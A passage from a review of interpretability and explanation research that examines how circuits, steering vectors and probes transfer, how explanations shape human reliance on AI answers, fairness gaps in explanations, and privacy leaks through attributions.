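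A circuit can fail to transfer even when the new prompts don't use a separate mechanism, because harder prompts may need everything that easier ones need and something more. In Llama, a circuit found on sums of three numbers also worked for sums of two, but a circuit found on sums of two did not work for sums of three. In cases like this, researchers can get a more general circuit by starting from the harder prompts. That does not help with names and letters, where neither circuit covers the other.

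These possibilities have different consequences for an auditor. A developer might claim to have found the circuit a model uses to refuse dangerous requests. If the only problem is averaging, sorting the test prompts more carefully could complete the explanation of how the model refuses. But if the model never treated dangerous requests as one category, a request of an untested kind may use connections that appear in none of the circuits.

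### Steering vectors with new prompts

Steering vectors also depend on the prompts used to build them. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) covers vectors built from 40 datasets, on behaviours such as sycophancy, for Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. Each question offered two answers, one of which showed the behaviour. The researchers added each vector at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, measured the model's preference for that answer at each strength, and fitted a straight line to the results. The slope of the line is the steerability. If the line rises from −1 to 2 over this range, the steerability is 3/3 = 1.

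Steering was unreliable even on questions like those used to build the vector. In several datasets, it had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half of the questions, which an average over questions would hide. Some of the variation came from whether the answer showing the behaviour was labelled A or B, which should not matter. Tan and colleagues had balanced these labels when they built the vectors, so balancing the data is not enough to prevent this.

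They then added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, either in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) or in the user's message. To measure transfer, they compared the imported vector with one built for the new setting:

relative steerability = slope of the imported vector / slope of the local vector

Relative steerability is the imported vector's slope divided by the local vector's slope, both measured on the new prompts, so slopes of 0.6 and 0.9 give 0.67. Vectors that worked with the original prompts often still worked with the new ones, but steerability was lower on average, particularly in Qwen, and vectors for several behaviours transferred badly.

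The prompts in this study kept the same kinds of question and changed only the instructions around them. This makes the steering vectors' failures more worrying, because users and developers change instructions all the time. Barez and colleagues cite the study as evidence that steering vectors degrade on "related but distinct tasks", but it is not evidence about new tasks.

Steering vectors transferred best when the model already behaved similarly under the old and new instructions. This is a problem for users of steering, because they usually want behaviour that the model would not otherwise show.

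Later work has begun to identify when steering succeeds. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) raises the possibility that many failures occur because steering pushes in a straight line, while the model does not represent the behaviour that way. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) tests a measure called linear accessibility, which reflects how well a concept is organised in the space of the model's outputs. Across 24 families of simple two-way concepts, the measure correlated with the largest effect of steering at between 0.86 and 0.91 in five models. A developer could use such a measure to rule out unpromising vectors in advance. But these effects are changes in the probability of particular outputs, so a high correlation does not guarantee control over a long conversation.

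Some steering directions transfer well. In *Gaze Heads* (2026), researchers steered a model that processes images and text to describe a different panel of a picture strip. The intervention changed the answer in 92–99% of cases across three new phrasings of the question, and in 90–97% when the strips had three, four or six panels. Choosing a panel is a much narrower task than sycophancy, and the model probably has to do this to answer at all. That may be why the direction is so reliable, though one case cannot establish the reason.

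Even if a steering vector transfers reliably, it may not be the model's own representation of a concept. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) added a second vector at right angles to a working one and found that the original and altered vectors mostly had similar effects, even when the topic or genre of the prompts changed. The differences were larger for truthfulness and agreeableness, at about 0.7 standard deviations. The study attributes these larger differences to noisy scoring, but noise increases the standard deviation, which would normally make such a figure smaller.

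### Probes with new kinds of question

Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, tested whether probes and SAE features that detect if a question is answerable still work on new kinds of question. They used Gemma 2 and 2,000 questions from SQuAD, a dataset in which some questions have no answer in the accompanying passage. They trained a linear probe on the model's activations and searched an SAE with about 131,000 features for single features that separated answerable from unanswerable questions. On new SQuAD questions, the probe was right about 90% of the time and the best SAE features about 80%. They then tested both on four other datasets.

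| Dataset | What makes a question unanswerable | Result |
|---|---|---|
| IDK | The passage lacks the information | A few SAE features matched the linear probe |
| BoolQ | The passage belongs to a different yes-or-no question | SAE features did badly |
| Equations | One of the variables has no value | The probe and several SAE features did well |
| Celebrities | The question asks the age of someone who is not famous | A few SAE features did well, but the probe did badly |

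The probe's 90% accuracy on SQuAD was a poor guide to its accuracy on other datasets. These results come from the later of the two layers tested, and performance was generally worse at the earlier one. Training on BoolQ instead of SQuAD could make the results on the other datasets considerably worse, even though both training sets consist of questions about passages.

The search caused some of these failures. The SAE for the earlier layer contained good features for BoolQ, equations and celebrities, but a search based on SQuAD selected different ones. Combining several of the selected features improved accuracy on SQuAD, but elsewhere it did no better than the best single feature. A developer who has no examples from the new setting would not know which features to choose.

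The problem may also be the concept of answerability itself, as with addition. To answer a SQuAD question, the model has to find information in a passage, whereas to give a celebrity's age it has to recall information about the person. People can call both questions "answerable", but there is no obvious reason for a model to represent them the same way. Heindrich and colleagues tested only one model, so the pattern of successes might differ in another.

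Heindrich and colleagues cite more favourable evidence from Bricken and others, who found that SAE features used to detect text about biological weapons could transfer well to other languages, although a mismatch in text format could reduce performance. Detection of a subject with its own vocabulary probably transfers more easily than detection of whether a question has an answer.

A direction can also fail to transfer from one use to another in the same model. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compares a range of directions for the same concept. At one end are directions adjusted to separate examples, and at the other is the plain difference between two averages. In six combinations of model and concept, the best probes scored a random example of the concept higher than a random non-example 96–98% of the time. The best directions for steering were always closer to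 the plain difference than the best probes were. For truthfulness, at the same level of side effects, the best probe moved the model's answers only 21–64% as far as the plain difference did. A probe that detects dishonesty accurately may therefore be a weak tool for reducing it.

### What two models can have in common

Before researchers can test whether a circuit exists in another model, they have to decide what would count as the same circuit. They can't match attention heads by number, because the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary. Sean Trott's *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* distinguishes five ways two models can correspond. The examples in the table concern heads that attend to the previous token.

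| Correspondence | Example of a claim |
|---|---|
| Functional | Both models have heads that do this |
| Developmental | The heads appear after a similar amount of training |
| Positional | The heads are in the middle layers of both models |
| Relational | In both models, the heads supply information to later heads that continue repeated sequences |
| Configurational | The heads' weights lie in a similar region of the space of possible weights |

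Trott regards functional correspondence as the minimum and the other kinds as further evidence that two mechanisms are alike. To try out the scheme, he examined Pythia models with 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. Researchers had trained each size nine times with different random seeds on the same data. He gave the models sentences from ten English stories and scored each head h by its average attention to the preceding token:

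R_h = [1/(n − 1)] × Σ A_h(i, i − 1)

Here n is the number of tokens in the sentence, A_h(i, i − 1) is the head's attention from token i to the token before it, and the sum runs from the second token to the last. A head that always attended entirely to the preceding token would score 1.

In all four sizes, strong attention to the previous token appeared after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly 2 billion tokens. Its curves over training had an average correlation of 0.99 between seeds of the same size and 0.95 between different sizes. Larger models developed the pattern slightly earlier and more strongly. The position of the heads with this pattern was less consistent than the timing. In the smallest model, they formed in layer 3 with some seeds and in layer 4 with others, and position varied even more between sizes.

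The correlations make the timing look more precise than it is. Any two curves that start low, rise once and level off will correlate strongly, even if one rises somewhat later. Trott also looked at only 16 points in training, most of them in the first 1,000 of 143,000 steps. He measured where heads attend, not what they contribute to the output, so the study does not establish that heads in different models serve the same function. He chose a simple pattern and closely related models because he reasoned that findings that did not generalise here would be unlikely to generalise anywhere.

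Other studies have found more complex mechanisms that recur across models. Tigges and others, cited by Trott, found that several circuits, including one for making verbs agree with their subjects, developed similarly in Pythia models of different sizes. Olsson and others found the attention heads that continue repeated sequences in models of many sizes, at similar relative depths. Zhang and others found analogous circuits in models trained on different languages. Trott suggests that the repeated-sequence mechanism generalises well because it deals directly with tokens and helps to predict the next one, so training will tend to produce it in any language model. That reason does not apply to a category invented by people, such as "answerability".

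Two models, or two languages within one model, can also share components that carry different information. Franco and colleagues traced the indirect-object task in four languages and found that a model reused the same components, but the signals between them were often specific to one language, with smaller differences between related languages. A researcher who compared only the components would have concluded that the circuit was the same in every language, but an intervention designed to block an English signal could fail in another language.

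Findings may not need to transfer between models if software can quickly find the circuits in each new one. Trott replies that researchers would still need a way to describe how these circuits resemble each other. That is a good reason for scientists to want a theory, but a company checking one model would do better to examine that model than to extrapolate from others. However, examining a large model in detail is expensive.

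### Other architectures and larger models

Claims about where a mechanism is located in a model mean less when the architecture changes. Mamba and RWKV, two alternatives to the transformer, do not use standard attention. They may continue repeated sequences, but they cannot do so with a pair of ordinary attention heads, so any similarity to the transformer mechanism has to be in function. Barez and colleagues report that researchers have adapted steering vectors, knowledge editing and circuit evaluations to such models or to ones that process images, with varying success. Diffusion language models raise a different problem because they fill in several tokens at once over repeated passes, whereas most circuit studies measure a preference between two possible next tokens.

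Mixture-of-experts models are transformers in which a router sends different inputs through different experts. If the router chooses two of eight experts at each layer, there are 28 possible pairs per layer and more than 600,000 combinations over four layers, so researchers have far more possible pathways to search. A circuit found on one set of prompts is no evidence about experts that those prompts never reached. It is also difficult to separate an intervention's own effect from its effect on routing.

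The models in these studies are also small. The largest has 410 million parameters in Trott's study, about 2 billion in Sun's and in Franco and colleagues', 8 billion in Rai and colleagues', and 14 billion in Tan and colleagues'. One reason is the computation required. Barez and colleagues report that training the replacement networks used for circuit tracing can take thousands of GPU-hours for a 9-billion-parameter model, and they consider the approach intractable for frontier models.

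Small models also limit what researchers can study. Rai and colleagues had to leave GPT-2 out of two of their four tasks, because it solved none of the addition problems and at most 55% of the problems in any version of the entity binding task. Researchers cannot use GPT-2 to study behaviours that appear only in much larger models, such as writing and repairing a long program. Mechanisms do not necessarily become easier to describe in bigger models, either. Franco and colleagues could give a reliable short description of 63% of the signals in GPT-2, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma 2 2B, though these models differ in more than size.

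One argument for extrapolating to larger models is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis of Huh and others, which predicts that larger models trained on more data will represent the world in increasingly similar ways. If it is right, and if similar representations lead to similar mechanisms, findings from an 8-billion-parameter model should be a better guide to frontier systems than findings from GPT-2. Trott's curves were more alike for larger models, which fits the prediction, but Trott compared only one attention pattern, in models with at most 410 million parameters.

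A developer with access to a frontier model's weights can avoid some extrapolation from other models by building probes and steering vectors on that model directly, since both require relatively few resources. Barez and colleagues note that methods requiring few resources, such as probes, often give only a coarse understanding. An outside auditor who can use the model only through an API cannot build either, and has to rely on the developer's findings or on studies of smaller public models.

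## How explanations affect the people who rely on them

Most people who read a model's explanation have to take it on trust, much like an auditor who has to rely on a developer's findings. Patients and loan applicants, for example, usually can't check whether the model's answer is right or whether the explanation describes how the model reached it. They can see whether the explanation is clear, detailed and free of obvious mistakes, so they may judge the answer by those qualities instead.

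Judging an answer by its explanation is often sensible with human experts, because people who don't understand a subject usually struggle to explain it well. It works much less well with language models, which also write fluent explanations of wrong answers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model is right 60% of the time, and that its explanation looks convincing for 90% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones. A convincing explanation should then raise a reader's confidence from 60% to only about 63%, which is 0.54/(0.54 + 0.32). If it raises her confidence to 85%, it has misled her, even if nobody intended to deceive her.

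*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) defines overreliance as accepting an AI system's incorrect output or leaving a decision to the system when that is inappropriate. For example, a doctor might accept a wrong diagnosis without comparing it with the patient's symptoms. Overreliance differs from trust, which is a willingness to give the system the benefit of the doubt. A person can trust a system without following its advice in a particular case.

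### Accepting right and wrong answers

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested people who could follow an explanation but usually could not solve the problem themselves. They recruited high-school graduates online and gave each eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a competitive entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges, along with DeepSeek-R1's answers, four of which were correct. Participants judged whether each answer was correct and earned a 25-cent bonus for each accurate judgment.

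Each of five groups of 25 people saw something different alongside the answers. GPT-4o-mini wrote the summaries, and DeepSeek-V3 wrote the arguments.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers detected | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 45.8% | 47.3% |
| R1's reasoning trace | 75.0% | 46.0% | 41.9% |
| A summary of the trace | 66.0% | 49.0% | 43.6% |
| An argument that the answer is correct | 74.0% | 42.0% | 43.9% |
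| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 53.1% | 40.9% |

False trust is the share of accepted answers that were wrong:

false trust = wrong answers accepted / all answers accepted

People who saw the reasoning trace accepted 75% of the right answers and 54% of the wrong ones. Since there were equal numbers of each, false trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was 54/(54 + 75), or 41.9%. This was lower than in the group that saw only the answers, but only because the trace group accepted more right answers. The two groups detected wrong answers almost equally often.

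Palod and colleagues claim in their abstract that traces and one-sided arguments increased acceptance of answers whether or not they were correct, but their table supports this only in part. Traces left the acceptance of wrong answers unchanged, and one-sided arguments raised it by about four percentage points. They report no significance tests for these comparisons. Each group judged about 100 wrong answers, so the difference between two groups has a standard error of about seven points, even if every judgment was independent. Two-sided arguments are a promising idea, but their advantage in detecting errors was also about seven points, so this experiment is too small to show that they work.

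Traces and one-sided arguments both increased the acceptance of right answers by about 14 points, which was the clearest effect. In this experiment, explanations made people more willing to agree with the model when it was correct but did little to help them notice its errors.

Participants also said that 83.0% of the one-sided arguments had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, compared with only 56.5% of R1's own reasoning traces. DeepSeek-V3 had written the one-sided arguments after R1 produced the answers, so they were plausible to participants but could not be faithful accounts of how R1 reached those answers.

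When people found a trace helpful, they judged the answer correct 86.7% of the time, compared with 35.6% when they did not. We would expect this gap if they were using the trace's quality as a substitute for evidence. But they rated the trace after judging the answer, so some may have called it helpful because they had already accepted the answer.

### Trust in wrong answers

In *When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026), 205 participants each saw 40 questions from MMLU, with an answer and an explanation for every question. Ten of the answers were right and 30 were wrong, and the explanations used the same range of styles for both. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 and said what they had based it on.

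People said they had relied on the explanation in about 65% of cases. When they did, their average trust was 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones, which was not a statistically significant difference. When they said they had relied on their own knowledge, the averages were 4.47 and 5.76. Trust in wrong answers was about one point lower on easy questions than on hard ones, which fits the idea that people depend more on an explanation when they know less.

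The first comparison probably makes readers look more gullible than they are. People who recognise an error are likely to say they relied on their own knowledge, so the cases where they named the explanation are mostly ones where they noticed nothing wrong. Fan and colleagues had also removed the explanations that scored lowest for trustworthiness before the study began. Because nobody saw the answers without an explanation, the study can't show how much of the trust came from the explanations.

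In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people followed the AI's predictions significantly more often when they saw a neutral explanation than when they saw the prediction alone, but their decisions did not become measurably more accurate. More persuasive explanations did not increase reliance further, and the most extreme ones may have put people off.

Explanations can raise people's average score even if they get no better at telling right advice from wrong. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that explanations raised the share of correct advice people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. The share of incorrect advice they overrode went from 40.0% to 37.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. If the advice is usually right, people who simply follow more of it will make better decisions on average. The paper warns against reading the gain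 as evidence that people became better at judging which advice was right.

### Studies in which explanations helped

A user study in *LLM4Trust* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) had a much more favourable result. Twenty volunteers estimated how far one member of an online community trusted another, based on who trusted whom in the surrounding network. They answered twelve questions twice, once with a language model's step-by-step reasoning and once without. The reasoning raised their accuracy by 28.97% and their confidence by 24.73%.

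Several differences in the task and design could explain why this result looks so unlike that of Palod and colleagues:

- **What people had to do:** The volunteers worked out an answer of their own. They did not have to decide whether to believe the model's answer, because Wang and colleagues had hidden it.
- **What the explanation could teach:** The volunteers knew some mathematics but had never done this kind of task. The reasoning could show them a method, such as following a chain of people from one member to the other, which they could then apply themselves. A few hundred words cannot teach someone enough physics to solve a hard exam problem.
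- **How the study treated errors:** The reported accuracy does not separate cases in which the model's reasoning was sound from those in which it was wrong, so it cannot show whether people noticed bad reasoning.
- **Repeated questions:** Each volunteer saw every question twice. Practice would exaggerate the benefit if the version with reasoning usually came second. If it came first, people could remember the reasoning when they answered the other version, which would hide some of the benefit.

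The study shows that a model's reasoning can help people do an unfamiliar task. It didn't test whether explanations help people spot wrong answers, so it doesn't contradict the finding that they help little with this.

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) pose a stronger challenge in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, which did measure how people responded to wrong answers. Eighty people, in four groups of 20, each answered ten logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test. ChatGPT-5's answers were right for six of the ten. To correct an error, a participant had to reject the model's answer and choose the right one.

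| Shown with the model's answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers corrected | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| The model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| An expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| A probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

The model's explanations improved results on both important measures, which people's greater willingness to agree with the model cannot explain. The group that saw the explanations was also the only one to exceed the model's own accuracy of 60%, but it still left more than half of the model's errors uncorrected. The groups were small, and the paper reports the same test statistic for error correction and overall accuracy, so one of the two may be a copying mistake.

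The same team found no such benefit on visual puzzles, in which people had to work out the missing panel of a pattern. Among 100 people in five groups, those who saw a language model's explanation corrected only 16.2% of its errors, the lowest rate of any group with AI support, though the differences between groups were not statistically significant. In a separate study, 27 people answered each puzzle three times:

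1. Before they saw any AI output, they were right 37.0% of the time.
2. After they saw the AI's answer, they were right 49.8% of the time, and their confidence hardly changed.
3. After they saw an explanation as well, their accuracy was 48.8%, but their average confidence rose from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5.

The explanation had made people surer of their answers without making the answers better.

### Something to check against

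One likely reason for the difference is that LSAT questions contain everything needed to check the explanation. If the model claims that an argument assumes something, the reader can reread the argument to check. Participants could also see the visual puzzles, but comparing a verbal description with a pattern of shapes is harder. Cohen and colleagues did not test this reason, and conclude only that the best form of support depends on the task.

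*Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) cites Fok and Weld's argument that explanations rarely help people and AI systems do better together than either does alone, because most explanations do not let people verify the answer. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compared an explanation with the evidence itself. Participants checked claims that an AI system had supposedly extracted from news articles about endangered animals. About 30% of the claims were wrong. One group saw the full article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third saw an explanation by a language model that the researchers had told to justify the answer.

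People checked answers faster with the paragraphs or the explanations than with the full article. Those given the paragraphs judged the facts about as well as those given the full article, but those given explanations accepted more answers and missed more errors. This happened even though the model, which was told to justify every answer, sometimes explained why an answer was wrong. That instruction makes this a hard test for explanations, but explanations that defend an answer already given are common in practice.

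The review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises similar findings by Kim and others. In a large experiment, explanations alone increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. Cited sources and visible inconsistencies in the explanations of wrong answers both reduced overreliance. In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026), people found a chatbot's false claims about data less believable when they could open the analysis steps behind each claim. Showing the program code was less effective, presumably because fewer people could read it.

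Warnings are a weaker remedy. In a 400-person trial described in the same review, Bo and others tested a standing disclaimer, highlights on uncertain words, and advice that implied the answer without stating it. Each reduced overreliance in at least some conditions, but they generally did not help people judge when to rely on the model. A person who becomes suspicious of everything rejects more right answers as well as more wrong ones.

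A loan applicant can compare the stated reason for a decision with her own file, and may notice that her income was recorded incorrectly. But she often can't see other applicants' files or run the model again with a different income, so she can't tell whether income was really the reason.

### Two ways for explanations to be unequal

Explanations may also serve some groups of people worse than others. This can happen in two ways, which need different tests.

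The first concern is lower faithfulness for some groups. Veldanda (2026), in *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, traces this concern to two papers from 2022. Balagopalan and others audited simple models that, like LIME's, approximate a more complex model, using data from finance, healthcare, university admissions and criminal justice. They found that the approximations matched the complex model substantially better for some protected groups than for others. Dai and others formally defined such gaps, in stability as well as accuracy, for attribution methods including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. In 2025, Dhaini and others studied gender differences in explanations of language models.

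Average agreement can hide a gap between groups. Suppose an approximation used to explain a model agrees with it for 95% of men and 75% of women, and 90% of the people in the data are men. Overall agreement is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 75% = 93%, although the explanation is wrong about the model for one woman in four. A woman who follows it may spend months improving something that had no influence on the decision.

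The second problem is a difference in how explanations are written, such as their tone, length or amount of hedging. Two explanations can be equally faithful even if one says what the applicant could improve and the other says only that she "does not meet the requirements". Two equally long and polite explanations can also differ in how accurately they describe the model. Both problems can occur even when the decisions themselves are fair.

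### Differences in length, tone and hedging

Veldanda, an independent researcher, studied mainly the second kind in a single-author preprint. The study uses 80 descriptions of people in hiring, medical triage, credit and legal cases. Each description has two versions that differ only in a name or another sign of gender, race, age or religion. Five models explained both versions, which gave 400 pairs of explanations for most measures.

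| Dimension | Measures | Average gap within a pair |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Words; distinct reasons | 29.9 words; 3.7 reasons |
| Sentiment | Score from −1 (negative) to +1 (positive) | 0.364 |
| Hedging | Weighted count of cautious phrases per word | 0.0096 |
| Link to the decision | Difference from an explanation of the opposite decision | 0.126 |
| Complexity | School-grade reading level; variety of words; share of technical terms | 2.0 grades; 0.045; 0.011 |

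The fourth dimension may look like a measure of faithfulness. The researcher asks the same model to justify the opposite decision, turns both explanations into vectors, and calculates

score = 1 − cos(explanation, explanation of the opposite decision)

A low score means that the model writes much the same thing whether the person succeeds or fails. Every prompt stated the decision and asked the model only to explain it, so the model had made no decision of its own that the explanation could describe faithfully or unfaithfully. Veldanda therefore calls the score a heuristic and treats the results as exploratory.

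All eight measures showed statistically significant gaps, with p-values below 10⁻⁶², but these p-values mean very little because the tests used absolute differences. If one explanation has 120 words and the other 130, the gap is 10 whichever group received the longer one. The test then checks whether the typical gap is above zero, which is nearly certain for any two texts that are not identical. With 400 gaps that are all above zero, it gives a p-value of about 10⁻⁶⁷ however small the gaps are, and the study reports values very close to that for several measures.

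The effect sizes have the same flaw. Veldanda divides the average absolute gap by its standard deviation and counts a result of 0.8 or more as large. If the differences were pure noise with a normal distribution, the result would be about 1.32, which is higher than any of the eight overall results (0.46 to 0.86). The study describes no control in which the two versions had different names that suggest the same group, so nobody can tell how much of the variation is related to group membership.

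The signed differences are more informative because they show which group received more. Only four of the 25 that Veldanda reports were significant, and about one would be expected by chance. Explanations for women were 17.3 words longer than those for men and gave 1.25 more reasons. Explanations for Muslims gave 1.55 fewer reasons than those for Christians and were slightly harder to read, but both results come from 40 pairs built from only eight descriptions. None of the five differences between racial minorities and white people was significant. The paper opens with an invented example in which a white man receives a helpful rejection and a Black woman a curt one, but its data do not show this as a general pattern.

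These differences do not necessarily harm people. The study classes the average gap in hedging as large, but it amounts to about one extra mildly cautious phrase per 100 words, which few readers would notice. Seventeen extra words could contain a useful suggestion or just padding, and nobody asked human readers to judge. Leaving out three reasons could matter a great deal if one of them was a problem the applicant could fix.

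Rare extreme cases are a better reason for concern than the averages. Qwen3 32B sometimes wrote fewer than ten words for one person and several paragraphs for another with the same file. Someone who receives the short version is clearly worse off, whether her name or chance caused the difference. One possible cause of the short explanations is the 512-token limit on responses, because Qwen3 can use some of those tokens for hidden reasoning, which Veldanda removed before measuring the explanation.

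Veldanda also told the two models with the largest gaps to ignore personal characteristics or to give everyone equally detailed explanations. Neither instruction significantly reduced the gaps in length, sentiment, hedging or complexity. Veldanda suggests that the models learnt these inequalities in training. Random variation would explain the result equally well, since a model told to be fair can still write two different texts.

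### Two applicants with equivalent files

Real applications differ in wording as well as names. Suppose two people apply for the same loan with the same income, debts and two-year gap in employment. One writes, "I was out of work for two years because I was looking after my mother." The other writes, "Career break, 2022–2024 (family care)." The bank's model rejects both applications. The first applicant learns that the reason was her employment gap, and the second that it was her debts.

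There are at least three ways this could happen:

- **The explanation method is noisy.** If the bank uses SHAP with too few samples, another run on the same file could give a different reason.
- **The model treats the two wordings differently.** Both reasons may then be faithful, and the fault lies in the model. A more stable explanation method would only conceal it.
- **Either reason was enough for a refusal.** The model may have counted both the gap and the debts against both people, while the explanation named only one. Each applicant then has a reason that is true but incomplete.

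The third possibility can harm the applicant even though nobody has said anything false. The second applicant might spend a year paying off her debts, apply again, and be refused because of the employment gap. She would have been better off with both reasons, or with a tested statement of what would have changed the decision.

The first applicant may also find it harder to object. She can't change a past gap, whereas the second applicant has a clear way to improve her chances. If they compared letters, they would have good grounds to doubt both reasons, but applicants rarely see each other's letters.

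This instability could be unfair, because people who write in a second language, use a dialect or have no help with the form tend to describe the same facts differently. In the Workday study of word scores, substituting synonyms or back-translating the text rarely changed which word was most important, but deleting or shuffling words changed it far more often. Fluent applicants who choose different words may therefore receive fairly consistent reasons, while those whose text is fragmentary or ungrammatical may not. This remains a hypothesis, because the study altered texts artificially and did not compare groups of writers.

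A bank could test it by taking a set of files, rewording each in several ways that real applicants from different groups might use, and checking whether the stated reason changes more between groups than within them. The comparison within groups would be the control that Veldanda's study lacks. The bank should also repeat the explanation on identical text, to separate noise in the method from the effect of wording, and run the model without each stated reason to see whether the refusal stands.

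## Privacy, concealed bias, misuse and legal duties

When a bank explains why it refused an application, it also reveals information about its model, which was trained on other people's records. The explanation can therefore expose private details about those people.

### How attributions can reveal training data

Researchers usually measure such leaks with membership inference, in which an attacker who already has someone's record tries to find out whether developers used it to train the model. The answer can be sensitive. *Explaining the Model, Protecting Your Data* (Huang, Pawelczyk and Lakkaraju, 2024) gives the example of a model that predicts the best treatment for a disease. Anyone whose medical record was used to train it has that disease.

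The first extensive study of this risk was by Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*. Training pushes a model's decision boundary, where the prediction switches from one label to another, away from the training examples. A small change to one of those examples then hardly affects the output, so its gradient scores are all close to zero. New records lie near a boundary more often, and their scores tend to be larger and more uneven. The attack measures this unevenness as

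Var(φ) = Σ (φ_i − φ̄)²

where φ_i is the score of feature i and φ̄ is the average score. If the result is below a threshold, the attacker guesses that the record was in the training data. With invented scores of 0.1, 0 and −0.1, the result is 0.02, while scores of 1, 0 and −1 give 2. A threshold of 0.5 would mark only the first record as training data.

The attack succeeded on shopping histories with 600 features and hospital stays with 6,170, but did no better than guessing on two datasets with far fewer features. Memorisation partly explains the difference. The model for hospital stays was right 98% of the time on its training data but only 52% on new records, whereas a model for census records scored 85% on both. The image models had also memorised their training data, but the attack failed on them because gradients varied so much from one image to the next.

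Shokri and colleagues also found that an explanation did not help an attacker who already had a stronger signal, such as the model's error on the record. The extra risk is therefore greatest when a company releases only a label and an explanation. The attack failed completely against SmoothGrad. The researchers attribute this to the unnatural inputs that SmoothGrad averages over, which can also make explanations less faithful.

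Huang and colleagues later showed that explanations can also reveal whether an image was in the training data. Their attacker trains models with and without the record in question and checks which group the real model's explanation resembles. On one image dataset, with a threshold that wrongly flagged 0.1% of the records outside the training data, this attack found 2.5% of the records inside it, compared with 0.12% for the older attack. Although it misses 97.5% of the training records, about 96% of the records it flags are training data if half of all the records are. *SoK (2026)*, a review of privacy attacks through explanations, therefore emphasises detection rates at low false-positive rates over average accuracy. The review also warns that leakage depends on the number of features and classes and on overfitting, so no explanation method has a fixed level of risk.

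Membership is only one of the things an explanation can reveal. Allana, Kankanhalli and Dara (2025), in *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed 57 articles published from 2019 to 2024, which also cover these attacks:

- **Attribute inference:** the attacker works out a sensitive attribute, such as race or gender, from someone's explanation.
- **Reconstruction:** the attacker recovers training records. *DeepLeak (2026)* also cites an attack that rebuilt people's private inputs from Shapley values and worked on leading commercial platforms.
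- **Model copying:** the attacker uses explanations to train an imitation of the model.

Training data is easiest to reconstruct when the explanation consists of training examples, as in methods that return the records with the most influence on a decision. Shokri and colleagues could recover almost an entire dataset from such explanations if its records had many features. Records of minorities were at high risk because unusual records tend to have more influence on the model.

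### Private text and faithful explanations

Nearly all of these attacks target models of tables or images. Dhaini, Meisenbacher and colleagues (2025), in *When Explainability Meets Privacy*, call the subject "largely unexplored" in language processing. Their own study does not attack explanations. It tests what happens to attributions when developers protect the training text with differential privacy, which adds noise to limit what anyone can learn about one person. For a program M that rewrites texts at random, the guarantee is

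Pr[M(x) = y] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) = y]

for any two original texts x and x′ and any rewritten text y. With ε = 1, one original can be at most 2.7 times as likely as another to produce the same rewritten text. A larger ε means less noise and a weaker guarantee.

The researchers used three rewriting programs. TEM replaces one word at a time, DP-Prompt has a language model paraphrase the text, and DP-BART adds noise to a vector that represents the whole text. They ran each program at three privacy levels on film-review sentences (SST-2), news articles (AG News) and customer reviews (Trustpilot). They then trained five encoders on each version and explained the results with gradients, Integrated Gradients, LIME and SHAP.

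Their published score mixes faithfulness with how well the model classifies:

S_α = α × F1 + (1 − α) × E

E, the faithfulness part of S, combines two versions of comprehensiveness and two of sufficiency, all rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A high S can come from good classification alone, but the study reports S for several values of α, so E can be calculated separately: E = (3 × S_0.25 − S_0.75) / 2. The table gives E, averaged over the models and explanation methods.

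| Training text | AG News | SST-2 | Trustpilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| TEM, most private | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| TEM, least private | 0.74 | 0.31 | 0.41 |
| DP-Prompt, most private | 0.69 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| DP-Prompt, least private | 0.71 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| DP-BART, most private | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| DP-BART, least private | 0.64 | 0.34 | 0.41 |

When the middle level of privacy is included, faithfulness was lower than for the original text in 23 of 27 cases, including every case on SST-2 and Trustpilot. The mixed score can rise even when faithfulness falls. On Trustpilot, the least private version of DP-BART scored higher than the original text (0.542 against 0.526) even when faithfulness had three quarters of the weight, because better classification outweighed the fall in faithfulness.

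Dhaini and colleagues describe cases in which private text scored higher than the original as a sign that privacy can improve explainability. The four cases in which faithfulness itself rose, all on AG News, may instead be due to one model that trained badly on the original text. Scores for the original articles had a standard deviation of 0.20 across the five models, compared with 0.01 to 0.03 in those four cases. One badly trained model would explain both the wide spread and the low average.

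The low scores at the strictest settings may reflect poor models rather than poor explanations. If heavy noise prevents a model from learning anything, its output hardly changes whichever words a researcher deletes, so comprehensiveness is low for any explanation.

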